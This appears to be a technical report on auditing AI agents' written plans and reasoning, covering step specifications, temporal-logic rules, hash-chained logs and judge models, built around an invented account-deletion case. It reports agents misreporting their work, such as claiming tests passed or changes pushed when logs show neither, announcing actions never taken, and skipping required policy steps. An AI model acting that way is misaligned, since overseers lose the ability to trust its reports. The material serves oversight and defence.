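# Checking the Integrity of Chain-of-Thought Plans in AI Agents: Finding Skipped and Manipulated Reasoning Steps

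## What the integrity of a plan means, and which records can show it

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out, such as running programs, querying databases or sending messages. Many agents write out their reasoning and a plan before they act, and the people responsible for the work often judge it by reading this text. Checking the integrity of the plan means finding out how far they can rely on this text, which depends on whether it contains the steps it should, whether those steps are sound, whether the agent carried them out, and whether they affected the result.

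Oversight of agents already relies on this kind of reading. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that having a language model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both is common practice. The study's tests of new models before release also indicate that many of the properties this review depends on are weakening.

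### From written reasoning to action

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a question immediately or work towards the answer in writing, and this written working is called its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose legs measure 5 cm and 12 cm. A model typically writes that it needs the third side, calculates $c^2 = 5^2 + 12^2 = 169$, takes the square root to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

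People first got chain-of-thought text by telling a model to think step by step. Developers now also train reasoning models, which write at length before they answer or act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that this training mostly rewards the final answer, so the reasoning can take whatever form helps the model reach it. They give two reasons why the text may still be informative. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only as written text, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could do without it. Korbak and colleagues claim only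 that some of the reasoning for a hard task appears in the text, and they allow that other relevant reasoning may not.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, forms and executes plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. A tool call is a short structured message in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments, such as a function that deletes accounts and the number of the account to delete. Because the model cannot access the account database itself, the software around it, called the scaffold, reads the message, runs the function, and adds the result to the text the model reads before it writes again.

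The plan is the list of steps the agent says it will take, whether in the chain of thought or in a separate task list. An ordinary scaffold does not force the agent to follow its plan, so a model can list six steps and make tool calls for only four. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans with actions in 2,646 sessions in which developers used coding agents, and found that the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. Abandoning a step is not necessarily a fault, since an agent may discover partway through that the step is unnecessary. In those sessions, how much the agent's actions differed from its plan did not predict whether a developer later changed its code.

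### Three records and who writes them

A session can leave an auditor with three records. The model writes the chain of thought, which includes the plan, and the final report, a closing message explaining to the user what it did. The scaffold writes the action log, recording every tool call and its result as the calls happen.

This difference in authorship makes an audit possible, because an auditor can compare what the model wrote with a record it did not write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found unsupported claims that nobody could have caught from the reports alone. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass" at the end of a session whose log contained only file reads and text searches over the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

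The log has limits too. The model chooses the arguments of each call, so an identity check on the wrong customer still appears in the log as an identity check. The log also doesn't contain reasons. It can show that an agent looked up a balance and then deleted an account, but not whether the balance affected the deletion. An auditor needs the chain of thought for that, and often has little of it. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection contained any separate thinking text. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which looks more like a summary than the original.

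The final report is the weakest of the three as evidence of what happened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that it is not a reliable proxy for what an agent executed. Even an accurate report omits most of the agent's actions. The reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined referred to about one action in eleven, though much of that gap is due to length, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims.

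### The account-deletion example

Later sections return to this invented case. A company uses an agent to handle customer requests, and a customer asks it to delete her account. The company's rules require the agent to take six steps in order: verify her identity, check for a legal hold (an instruction to preserve records because of a lawsuit or an investigation), take a backup, get a manager's approval if money is owed on the account, delete the account, and confirm the deletion to her. The agent writes a plan, acts on it, and writes "all checks completed" in its final report.

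| Required step | Plan | Action log |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Present | Identity check, passed |
| Check for a legal hold | Absent | No call |
| Take a backup | Present | Backup, succeeded |
| Get approval if money is owing | Present, with the condition | Balance query, returned zero; no approval request |
| Delete the account | Present | Deletion, succeeded |
| Confirm to the customer | Present | Confirmation message, sent |

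The log contains no approval request, which is correct because the balance was zero and the condition never applied. The missing hold check is a real gap, but a reader could not detect it from either of the model's own texts. The plan looks like a sensible procedure, and "all checks completed" is true if "all" refers to the checks in the plan.

Real agents write reports like this one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." The pull request the user cared about tracked a different branch, in the contributor's own copy of the repository, so the work never reached it. The destructive part of the example is realistic too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tests its models for failures that include destructive actions in realistic work environments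 and hiding obstacles that keep a model from finishing a task.

### Why a correct outcome does not settle the matter

Suppose this customer's account had no hold. The database would end in the same state a careful agent would have left it in, the customer would be satisfied, and the agent would pass any test that checks only the result. But the agent would have succeeded by luck, and following the same procedure for a customer in litigation would destroy evidence.

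Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the right final state through a broken procedure. They rescored three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. A success now counted only if the run also met six conditions, including that the agent's actions respected company policy and that its claims about its actions matched its tool calls. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one condition. In the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Mistral-Large-3's fell from 0.68 to 0.16, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model it had beaten on outcomes alone.

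GPT-5, a language model, did the grading, including the grading of its own runs. The authors then read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and upheld about 94 to 95% of them. This suggests that the judge raised few false alarms, but it is less informative about the cases the judge missed. The six conditions also carry equal weight, so misstating a policy counts as much as giving a forbidden refund. All three models have since had successors. The study provides good evidence that outcome scores hide broken procedures, but weaker evidence about how much harm those procedures would do.

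*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs on a successor to τ-bench that had earned a perfect outcome score. The rules required agents to use a calculator tool, but in 11 instances the agent did the sum in its own text instead, as in "$248 + $259 = $507". An auditor has to record the required step as missing, even though the sum is right and the omission did no harm this time. The study also counted 449 instances of a message that combined text for the user with a tool call, which breaks the protocol but need not affect the customer.

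An agent can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that correctly answers "Animorphs", the name of a book series. The agent got there by assuming, without checking, that a phrase in the question referred to one of the books, which already presupposed the answer.

### Five questions about a record

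Integrity, then, is several properties, and an agent's record can have some of them without the others. An auditor can ask:

1. Is the record authentic?
2. Are the required steps present?
3. Is each step valid?
4. Did the agent carry out each step?
5. Did the stated steps influence the result?

This division originates in this report. The questions follow the order of an audit, since examining the logic of a text is of little use if somebody has altered it. Variants of the account deletion example show how a record can pass on one question and fail on the next.

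A summary of the chain of thought cannot show a plan's integrity, because it is not what the model wrote. An auditor might see "reviewed account status" where the original said that the agent would skip the hold register because it was slow to respond. The auditor could not learn about the planned skip from the summary, however closely they read it.

The example in the table is authentic but fails on presence, because the hold check is missing. In a variant that includes the check, the agent queries the register, finds a hold from last year, and writes that it may proceed because holds lapse after twelve months. Every required step is present, but the plan fails on validity because the company has no such rule. In another variant, the reasoning is valid, the register shows no hold, and the plan puts the backup before the deletion. That record fails on execution, because the log goes straight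 from the hold check to the deletion.

The last variant has no visible defect, since the plan contains all six steps, each is valid, and the log confirms them. But the request arrived with a note that the account "must go today", and the agent would have deleted it whatever the register returned. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this problem in terms of paths of influence. In faithful reasoning, the prompt $P$ affects the answer $A$ through the chain of thought $C$ ($P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$). In unfaithful reasoning, a direct path $P \rightarrow A$ bypasses the chain of thought, which may look plausible throughout. An auditor cannot tell from a single record which of the two happened. To find out, the auditor has to change the register's answer, or a sentence of the reasoning, and see whether the agent still deletes the account. Hint tests check for the same bypass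 by planting a clue in the prompt and looking for it in the reasoning.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently, so they use "faithful" to mean different things. Barez and colleagues require four things of a faithful chain of thought: that its steps make a difference to the conclusion (causal relevance), that the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning rather than some other factor (causal dependence), that the text discloses every critical cause (completeness), and that the reasoning meets the proper standards of logic or law (soundness). Yuan and colleagues call a step unfaithful when the available evidence does not support it, which is a matter of validity. *RFEval* (2026) requires both internal consistency and causal influence. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) sorts studies by whether they test the whole chain of thought or single steps within it.

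Here "faithfulness" refers only to the fifth question, whether the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer or action. "Coverage" is how much of the reasoning needed for the result is present in the text, "step validity" is whether a step follows from what comes before it, and "plan compliance" is how closely the actions match the planned steps and their order. Faithfulness and validity are separate because a model can reason badly and write that reasoning down accurately, which makes the text faithful but invalid. Barez and colleagues also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because the model can itself reason incorrectly.

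### Four ways for a step to be missing

An auditor cannot tell just from a step's absence in the text whether anything is wrong, and often nothing is. Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought can be faithful without spelling out every internal computation. The triangle solution, for example, does not need to explain how 12 squared comes to 144. Similarly, a plan can harmlessly say "verify identity" without naming each field to compare.

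Sometimes the agent does a step without writing it in the plan. If the log had contained a query to the hold register, the plan would have been a poor description of adequate work, and the log would have shown this. Steps that consist only of reasoning are harder to check because they leave no entry in any log. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates a triangle's third side as 16, then a few lines later adds the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction.

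The reverse case, a step written but not done, is worse for the reader because the text leads them to believe the step was done. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 did this repeatedly. After a customer agreed to a change, it would tell them it was going to make the change and then never issue the tool call. An auditor can find such a gap by checking the log for the expected call.

In the example, the agent neither included the hold check in its plan nor performed it. Reading the plan closely does not reveal the omission, because every line is reasonable, and comparing the plan with the log does not reveal it either, because the two agree. The auditor can find the omission only by also using a written specification of the steps the task requires.

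## Fixing the required steps and securing the record

To detect an omission like the missing hold check, an auditor needs both a specification of the required steps and a log complete enough that a missing query means the agent never made it, not that somebody removed the entry. Both must be in place before the agent starts work. An auditor who writes the specification after reading the run is likely to require the steps they have just seen, and nobody can recover reasoning that the software never stored.

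### Where the required steps come from

In some businesses, most of the specification already exists. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes drug manufacturing, where a contaminated delivery triggers a fixed procedure. Staff record the problem, classify its severity, contain it, look for the root cause and propose a correction, which somebody else has to approve. The company already maintains and audits the documents that set out these steps, so nobody can argue afterwards about whether a skipped step was required. Most uses of agents, such as browsing the web, have no such documents.

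Policies and regulations apply more widely than a procedure but are less exact. European manufacturing rules require a firm to investigate each deviation and determine its root cause, but they don't specify how a program could recognize an investigation in a log. Rombach and colleagues point out that such texts also leave preconditions implicit, and that several sets of rules can apply at once. They know of no method for combining these sets. Policies are most useful for prohibitions, such as the rule that whoever investigates a deviation may not approve the correction.

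If no document sets out the steps, an expert can list them, or do the task once and use the record as a reference plan. Experts know about steps that nobody wrote down. But their version is one way of doing the task, and other ways may be just as good.

A list of the tools the agent should use is quicker to write, and a program can compare it with the log directly.

The last source is an older idea from research on automated planning. For each action, somebody writes down what must be true before it (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects), usually in a language called PDDL. A checker starts with the initial facts and goes through the plan in order, confirming each action's preconditions and then adding its effects to the facts. Suppose deletion requires a verified identity, a clear hold register, a backup, and either a zero balance or an approval. In the example, the identity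 check, the backup and the balance query each add a fact. When the checker reaches the deletion, it has no fact about the hold register, so it stops and reports the missing precondition.

This method lets the agent take the backup before or after the hold check, because either order produces the same facts. It won't detect a missing confirmation message, which is not a precondition of anything, unless the author also lists that message among the facts that must hold at the end. It also covers only what the author thought of. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a planner that fills a container without checking that it is empty.

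### Writing rules about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for rules about sequences of events. $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every point from here on", $\mathsf{F}$ means "at this point or some later one", $\neg$ means "not", and $\rightarrow$ means "if ... then". The standard version describes sequences that never end, which suits a server that runs indefinitely. An agent's log ends, so an auditor needs the version for finite traces, which evaluates each rule on the entries up to the last one. For example, a log that ends with a deletion still unconfirmed breaks the rule "a confirmation follows every deletion" under the finite-trace version, whereas no log could break it under the standard version because the confirmation might still come.

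For the account deletion, let each letter be true at the log entry where the event happens: $b$ for a successful backup, $o$ for a balance query that shows money owing, $a$ for a manager's approval, $d$ for the deletion, and $c$ for the confirmation. One more operator is useful. $\neg d \;\mathsf{W}\; b$, with $\mathsf{W}$ for "weak until", means that no deletion happens until a backup has happened, and that if there is never a backup there is never a deletion. The rules are then:

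$$\neg d \;\mathsf{W}\; b \qquad \text{(no deletion before a backup)}$$

$$\mathsf{G}\,(o \rightarrow (\neg d \;\mathsf{W}\; a)) \qquad \text{(approval first if money is owing)}$$

$$\mathsf{G}\,(d \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,c) \qquad \text{(a confirmation follows every deletion)}$$

The ordinary "until" operator, $\mathsf{U}$, would be too strict here because it also requires the backup to happen eventually. An agent that found a legal hold and rightly stopped before the backup would fail the check. The approval rule, on the other hand, passes if the agent never looks up the balance, because $o$ is then never true. The specification therefore needs a further rule, $\neg d \;\mathsf{W}\; q$, where $q$ is a balance query that returned a result. Identity checks and hold checks take the same form, $\neg d \;\mathsf{W}\; v$ and $\neg d \;\mathsf{W}\; h$, where $v$ is a passed identity check and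 $h$ is a reply from the register that there is no hold.

The example log is $v, b, q, d, c$, in that order. To check the hold rule, a program reads the entries from left to right and tracks whether $h$ has appeared. The fourth entry, $d$, is a deletion, and $h$ has not appeared before it, so the run fails. The log satisfies all the other rules, including the approval rule, which it satisfies because $o$ never occurs.

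Because the letters don't contain account numbers, an agent that deletes two accounts in one session can satisfy the backup rule for both with a single backup, and the confirmation rule for both with a single confirmation at the end. The auditor can avoid this by splitting the log by account before applying the rules.

### What counts as proof of a step

A rule about backups can't be more reliable than its definition of $b$. For each step, the specification must name the log entry that proves the step was done, and it helps to also name entries that could be mistaken for proof.

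| Required step | Proof | Not proof |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | The identity service returned "passed" for the holder of the deleted account | A pass for another customer |
| Check for a legal hold | The register returned "no hold" for that account | A query that timed out |
| Take a backup | The backup service reported a finished, readable copy | "Backup started" |
| Get approval if money is owing | A balance of zero, or a decision entered under the manager's own login | The agent's request, or its statement that the manager agreed |
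| Delete the account | The database returned success | A call that returned an error |
| Confirm to the customer | The mail server accepted a message to her address after the deletion | A draft |

For some steps, no log entry can show whether the work was done properly. Rombach and colleagues note that process software can verify that an activity took place and that its output has the right form, but not that the content is adequate. For example, an agent could submit a well-formatted severity rating that is wrong. For such steps, the specification should name both a log entry and a reader to check the content, either a person or a judge (a language model that grades the work).

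They also propose using the specification earlier. If the process software decides which actions are available at each moment, the agent cannot call the deletion tool until the register has returned a result, so it cannot skip the check. They present a research agenda without test results, and they would keep the ordinary checks for content errors.

### A list of expected tools

Microsoft's Plan Validation uses the simplest kind of specification, a list of expected tools. *Introducing Plan Validation in Copilot Studio Kit* (Leibowitz, July 2025) presents it as part of an open-source kit for testing agents that companies build with Copilot Studio. The tester supplies a test request, the list, and the maximum deviation to accept. The software then calculates how far the tools the agent used deviate from the list. No language model judges the result, so the same run always gets the same verdict.

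In Leibowitz's example, a user in Colorado asked for parks with interesting things to do and a proper place to camp. The agent was expected to use tools that look up parks, campgrounds and activities. It used all three in one run, but in another it skipped the campground tool and wrote the camping details from what the model had learned in training. Both answers looked right, but the second could have sent the user to a campground that had closed.

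The comparison detects this kind of omission with little effort, but a list of tools doesn't specify the order of the calls or the conditions under which each one is required. An agent that queried the hold register after deleting the account would pass, and the tester would need separate tests for customers who owe money and customers who don't. The threshold Leibowitz describes is a single tolerance for the whole list, so if it is loose enough to allow a skipped confirmation, it may also allow a skipped hold check. For a task with one indispensable step, the tester should accept no deviation.

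### Letting a language model write the formulas

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to write it. VerifyLLM does this for household robots and checks the plan before the robot moves. A language model receives the task description, along with example descriptions and their formulas, and writes a formula for the task. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, checks that the formula is well formed. If it isn't, the system prompts the model again, up to three times. A language model then goes through the plan one action at a time, using the events named in the formula and up to five neighbouring actions on each side to decide whether to keep the action, move it, remove it, or insert a missing prerequisite. The system repeats the pass until the plan stops changing. In a plan for making tea, it would remove a second "pour tea" and insert the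 missing step of adding a tea bag.

At no point does a program test the plan against the formula. The model sees only the names of the events, so the order of the steps can drop out in translation without any effect on the procedure. This happens in the paper's own example. If $w$ stands for heating the water, $t$ for adding the tea and $s$ for serving, the formula for "Heat water, add tea, serve" is

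$$\mathsf{F}\,w \land \mathsf{F}\,t \land \mathsf{F}\,s$$

where $\land$ means "and". A robot that served an empty cup, then added tea, then heated the water would satisfy it. To keep the order, the formula has to nest the events, as in $\mathsf{F}(w \land \mathsf{F}(t \land \mathsf{F}\,s))$.

Grigorev and colleagues tested the system on plans generated by a small model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and compared them with reference plans from a dataset of household tasks.

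| Version | Missing actions per plan | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| VerifyLLM with Llama 3.2 as checker | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| VerifyLLM with Claude as checker | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| The same with Claude, without the formulas | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

With Claude, a much larger model, as the checker, order errors fell by more than two fifths. Nearly all of that gain remained when the researchers removed the formulas, whose effect they call relatively limited. The improvement seems to come from Claude's knowledge of housework. The result is close to negative for finding skipped steps, because the number of missing actions hardly changed with Claude and rose with the small model.

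### Specifications that are too strict

The reference plans may partly explain those figures. The researchers counted an action as present only if it matched an action in the reference plan after they converted both to lower case and removed prepositions. "Grab cup" instead of "take mug" would count as one missing action and one extra. All five models whose plans the researchers examined missed between 10.21 and 10.29 actions on average, although the largest had about six times as many parameters as the smallest. Because these averages vary so little across such different models, they probably include mismatched wording as well as real omissions.

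Their count of order errors is even stricter. It compares the two plans position by position, adding one error for each mismatch and one for each extra action. Suppose an agent performs the six steps of the account deletion correctly but first looks up the customer's name. Every step is then one position late, which makes six errors, and the extra lookup makes a seventh. This run would satisfy the temporal formulas, because they restrict only the order of the events they name.

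In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues tested a rule-based checker on 1,408 hand-labelled household actions. It found 22% of the faulty actions, and 71% of its alarms were correct. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model, found 80%, and 93% of its alarms were correct. Language models also made mistakes, such as flagging legitimate preparation as redundant and missing steps whose purpose became clear only much later in the plan. These results are strong evidence against using fixed rules to judge whether household actions are sensible, but weaker evidence against a rule such as "no deletion before a backup", which needs no common sense to apply because the company has already decided what it wants.

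### Specifications that say the wrong thing

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) notes that a well-formed formula can still mean something other than what its author intended. The paper therefore counts a translation as accurate only if it is logically equivalent to the intended formula. A syntax check like the one in VerifyLLM cannot establish this equivalence.

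*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined translations of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The language models were good at identifying events but weak at combining them. One model read "unless" as a plain negation, when the requirement meant "until a condition occurs". With the same mistake, the approval rule "Do not delete the account unless the manager has approved" would become $\mathsf{G}(\neg a \rightarrow \neg d)$, which forbids deletion at every entry that is not an approval. Since the approval and the deletion are separate entries, an agent that deleted the account after getting approval would still violate the rule.

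Models also leave out conditions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that they often translate a requirement correctly when it has a clear trigger, response and time span. But when a requirement said that only the user who started a call may talk and the others may only listen, the translations often covered only the speaker or only the listeners. An omission like this is more dangerous to an audit than an overly strict rule, because people notice false alarms and can fix the rule, but a missing condition raises no alarm.

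The auditor can guard against both mistakes by writing a few short logs before the agent runs, some that should pass and some that should fail, and testing the rules on them. For the account deletion, these would include a run that stops at a hold, one with money owed and no approval, and one that never looks up the balance. Someone who cannot read temporal logic can still say which of these runs are acceptable.

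### Raw reasoning and summaries of it

The second preparation is securing the record. The company that runs the agent controls the action log, but it usually gets the model from a provider, and the large providers no longer share the chain of thought as the model wrote it.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of its Claude documentation, states that no display setting returns the raw text of a model's thinking. Customers can get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on many models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking and the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only summaries of the reasoning, for safety reasons. Google's *Gemini が考えています*,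 a Japanese-language guide to its Gemini models, says that the summary of a reasoning step is optional and can be empty.

A company that hasn't changed the defaults may have stored nothing readable. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer and finding an encrypted field of about 600 characters with no text beside it.

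Summaries are still worth storing, as long as the auditor labels them as summaries. If a summary mentions the hold register, the auditor has reason to look for the query in the log. A missing mention is only weak evidence that the register was absent from the reasoning, because the summarising model may have left it out. Anthropic bills customers for the full reasoning, so the token count roughly shows how much the summary condensed, but not what it dropped. Asking the agent to repeat its reasoning in its answer is a poor substitute, because the agent would be writing a new text rather than copying the original, and Anthropic warns that several current models may refuse such requests.

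An auditor who needs the raw chain of thought can choose an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to return this text from the company's open-weight models. Its hosted models do not offer it. But most of the strongest models are available only through their providers.

### What compression removes

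Long sessions also lose text through what providers call compaction. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces the older part with something shorter. OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that carries forward the important state and reasoning. OpenAI's guide describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable" and says developers can drop everything before it to keep requests small. xAI's compaction also returns an encrypted item and removes verbose tool output.

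An audit may need that tool output as evidence. If the hold register's reply came early in a long session, a scaffold that keeps only what it sends to the model will lose the reply, and the auditor will be unable to tell whether the check was skipped or its record was lost. The scaffold should therefore write every message, tool call and result to separate storage as it arrives, before any compression. It should also log each compaction, because the agent works from a condensed version of its history after that point.

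### Signed and encrypted reasoning

Providers attach something like a seal to the reasoning. Anthropic returns each block of reasoning with a signature that contains the full text in encrypted form. The customer's software has to send the block back unchanged while the agent is using tools, and Anthropic's servers check that Claude generated it. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field that lets a Gemini model resume its reasoning after a tool call.

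Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on recent Claude models, the check also covers the exact conversation before the block. If someone changes the instructions, the tools or an earlier message and sends the conversation back, the server either drops the block and reports a mismatch or rejects the request.

These checks protect an auditor less than they might appear to. The customer-support version of Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* states that their purpose is to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The provider runs them only when the software sends a conversation back, so they don't detect later edits to a log stored on disk. McCanna points out that Anthropic holds the key, so the customer cannot decrypt the block and compare it with the summary. Google also lets developers use a placeholder value to skip validation and insert tool calls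 that the model never made, for example when they move a conversation over from another model. Acceptance by Google's server therefore doesn't prove that the model made every tool call in a conversation.

The encrypted blocks are still worth storing because they contain the only full copy of the reasoning the customer will ever hold. The provider could in principle decrypt them in a serious investigation.

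### A hash chain for the company's own log

The company can use a hash chain to detect later changes to its own records. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

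An agent might find a legal hold and delete the account anyway. To secure the record of the agent's steps, the scaffold hashes the first entry by itself, then hashes the text of each later entry together with the previous hash.

| Entry | Text | Input to the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 Hold register: active hold | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:03 Backup: succeeded | 7c1e + entry 2 | a940 |
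| 3 | 10:05 Account: deleted | a940 + entry 3 | 3fd2 |

Somebody later changes "active hold" to "no hold". When the auditor recalculates the first hash, they get b85a, which does not match the stored 7c1e. The editor could replace the stored hash too, but that changes the input to the second hash, which then no longer matches a940. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every hash from the altered entry to the end. This makes the chain consistent again and changes its last hash to, say, 91c7.

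The auditor can detect this only by comparing the log's last hash with a copy of the original, 3fd2, kept somewhere the editor could not reach, such as a server that another department runs. The auditor can also use this copy to detect a shortened log. If somebody deletes the third entry, the other two still match, but the last hash is a940 instead of 3fd2.

Entries written after the latest outside copy have no protection, because an editor can rewrite them and recalculate their hashes unnoticed. It therefore makes sense to send out a hash before any irreversible action, such as a deletion, and again when the session ends. The company can also make the specification the first entry in the chain, so that nobody can quietly drop a required step after seeing that the agent missed it.

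A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, or a call that was never recorded. If the backup tool reports success after writing an empty file, the chain preserves the false report. If the scaffold fails to record a call, the next entry follows the previous one and every hash still matches. An agent that can run commands on the machine where the log is written might also add false entries before the scaffold hashes them. The program that writes the log should therefore run where the agent's tools have no access, and should take each result directly from the service that produced it.

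## Reading the reasoning for missing and altered steps

Once the specification exists and the record is safe, a judge does much of the reading, because a busy agent writes far more reasoning than people can check. The judge looks for missing steps, like the hold check in the account deletion, and for steps that don't follow from earlier ones, like the claim that legal holds lapse after twelve months. In published tests, judges have been fairly good at detecting bad steps but poor at detecting missing ones. They also raise so many false alarms that an auditor needs to know a judge's error rates before acting on its flags.

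### How a judge reads a trace

A trace is the recorded reasoning, divided into numbered steps. A judge model can process the whole trace at once and identify the first step that goes wrong. It can also check each step in turn to see whether it follows from everything before it. This second method requires a separate model call for every step.

The prompt has to define what counts as a fault. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) prompts Claude Opus 5.5 to find the earliest wrong step, but to accept a step that reasons correctly from an earlier wrong result. Otherwise, one wrong number would make every step after it count as wrong. The verifier prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes critical errors from justification gaps, where the solution takes a step without showing that the step is valid. It also forbids the verifier from filling the gaps it finds.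 A strong model can often work out the missing step itself, and without this rule it may overlook the gap.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first step a checker rejects may only be where an earlier mistake becomes visible. For example, if an agent misreads an account number in step two, that step may look fine, and the error shows up only in step five, when the balance turns out to belong to someone else. An auditor should therefore read backwards from the flagged step.

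Grading individual steps comes from research on training models to do mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on a model's working with feedback on its answers alone. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues introduced PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels that mark steps in model-written solutions as correct, neutral or incorrect. A model trained on such labels is called a process reward model, and it gives each step in a solution a score, for instance between 0 and 1. It cannot score a missing step, although the step after the gap may get a low score. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) later used the PRM800K labels to test general-purpose judges.

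### Thought leaps

*Mind the Gap* (2025) gives a formal definition of a missing step. Call the question $s_0$ and the written steps $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n$. Let $V(s_k, s_{k+1})$ be true when the transition between two neighbouring steps is detailed enough and logically sound. The trace contains a thought leap between $s_k$ and $s_{k+1}$ if

$$V(s_k, s_{k+1}) = \text{False}.$$

Repairing the leap means finding steps $m_1, \ldots, m_j$ to insert between $s_k$ and $s_{k+1}$ so that each transition along the way is complete. Suppose a solution to the triangle problem begins "The third side is 13 cm". There is a leap between the question and this step, and adding the line $5^2 + 12^2 = 169 = 13^2$ repairs it.

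The definition doesn't specify how much detail is enough, which depends on the reader. The researchers avoided this problem by creating the gaps themselves. They took solutions of at least six steps, deleted one to three steps from most of them, and left about a fifth intact so that a model could learn when to add nothing. They then trained CoT-Bridge, a model with seven billion parameters, to find the gaps and then write the missing steps.

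On test solutions, 78.0% of the positions CoT-Bridge flagged were real gaps, and it found 78.4% of all the gaps. Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B, a general model about ten times as large, scored 34.0% and 33.6% on the same measures when given only a prompt. The comparison somewhat favors CoT-Bridge, because the same deletion procedure produced both its training examples and its test. Gaps that writers leave naturally may look different.

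The work was meant to improve training data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.7% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on repaired solutions, compared with 43.9% after training on the originals. The location of the repairs also mattered, since for a smaller Qwen model, repairs at the detected gaps added 3.4 points on average, while steps inserted at random positions added 0.6.

An auditor can use the first stage as it is but should be careful with the second, because a repaired trace contains the checker's guess about what the agent might have thought. The auditor must never record that guess as the agent's own reasoning, but can use it as a lead. For example, if the only way to get from "identity verified" to "safe to delete" is to assume that no hold exists, the auditor knows to look in the log for a query that checked for holds.

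### A five-point scale for coverage

Coverage can also be a matter of degree. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale that a judge can apply to any trace. The judge asks whether a person with the user's expertise could reach the model's output by following the text, without doing any non-trivial reasoning of their own.

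| Score | How much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, for example only filler |
| 1 | A few of the relevant ideas and steps |
| 2 | Some, with several important steps missing |
| 3 | Most |
| 4 | All, as in a complete proof |

Their prompt includes graded examples for a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A trace that only computes $\sqrt{25} = 5$ gets a 2 because it doesn't show where 25 came from. A trace with all the arithmetic but no mention of the Pythagorean theorem gets a 3.

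The scale deliberately excludes several other faults. Complete reasoning written in German for an English question gets a 4 for coverage and a 0 on a separate scale for legibility. A trace in which the model finds the right answer, rejects it because of a made-up law of triangles, and then gives it anyway also gets a 4. Emmons and colleagues apply the scale only to correct answers on hard tasks, where a model is likely to need its written reasoning. A 4 means that the trace contains sufficient reasoning, but it doesn't show that this reasoning produced the answer.

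They checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by deleting material from good traces, and the scores it gave fell as expected. They then scored five reasoning models, whose average coverage ranged from 95.3% to 99.4% of the maximum. They warn that the judge's own ability determines which steps it treats as too obvious to write down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies the same scale with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge and combines legibility $L$ and coverage $C$ as $\sqrt{LC}$, so a very low score on either one greatly lowers the combined score.

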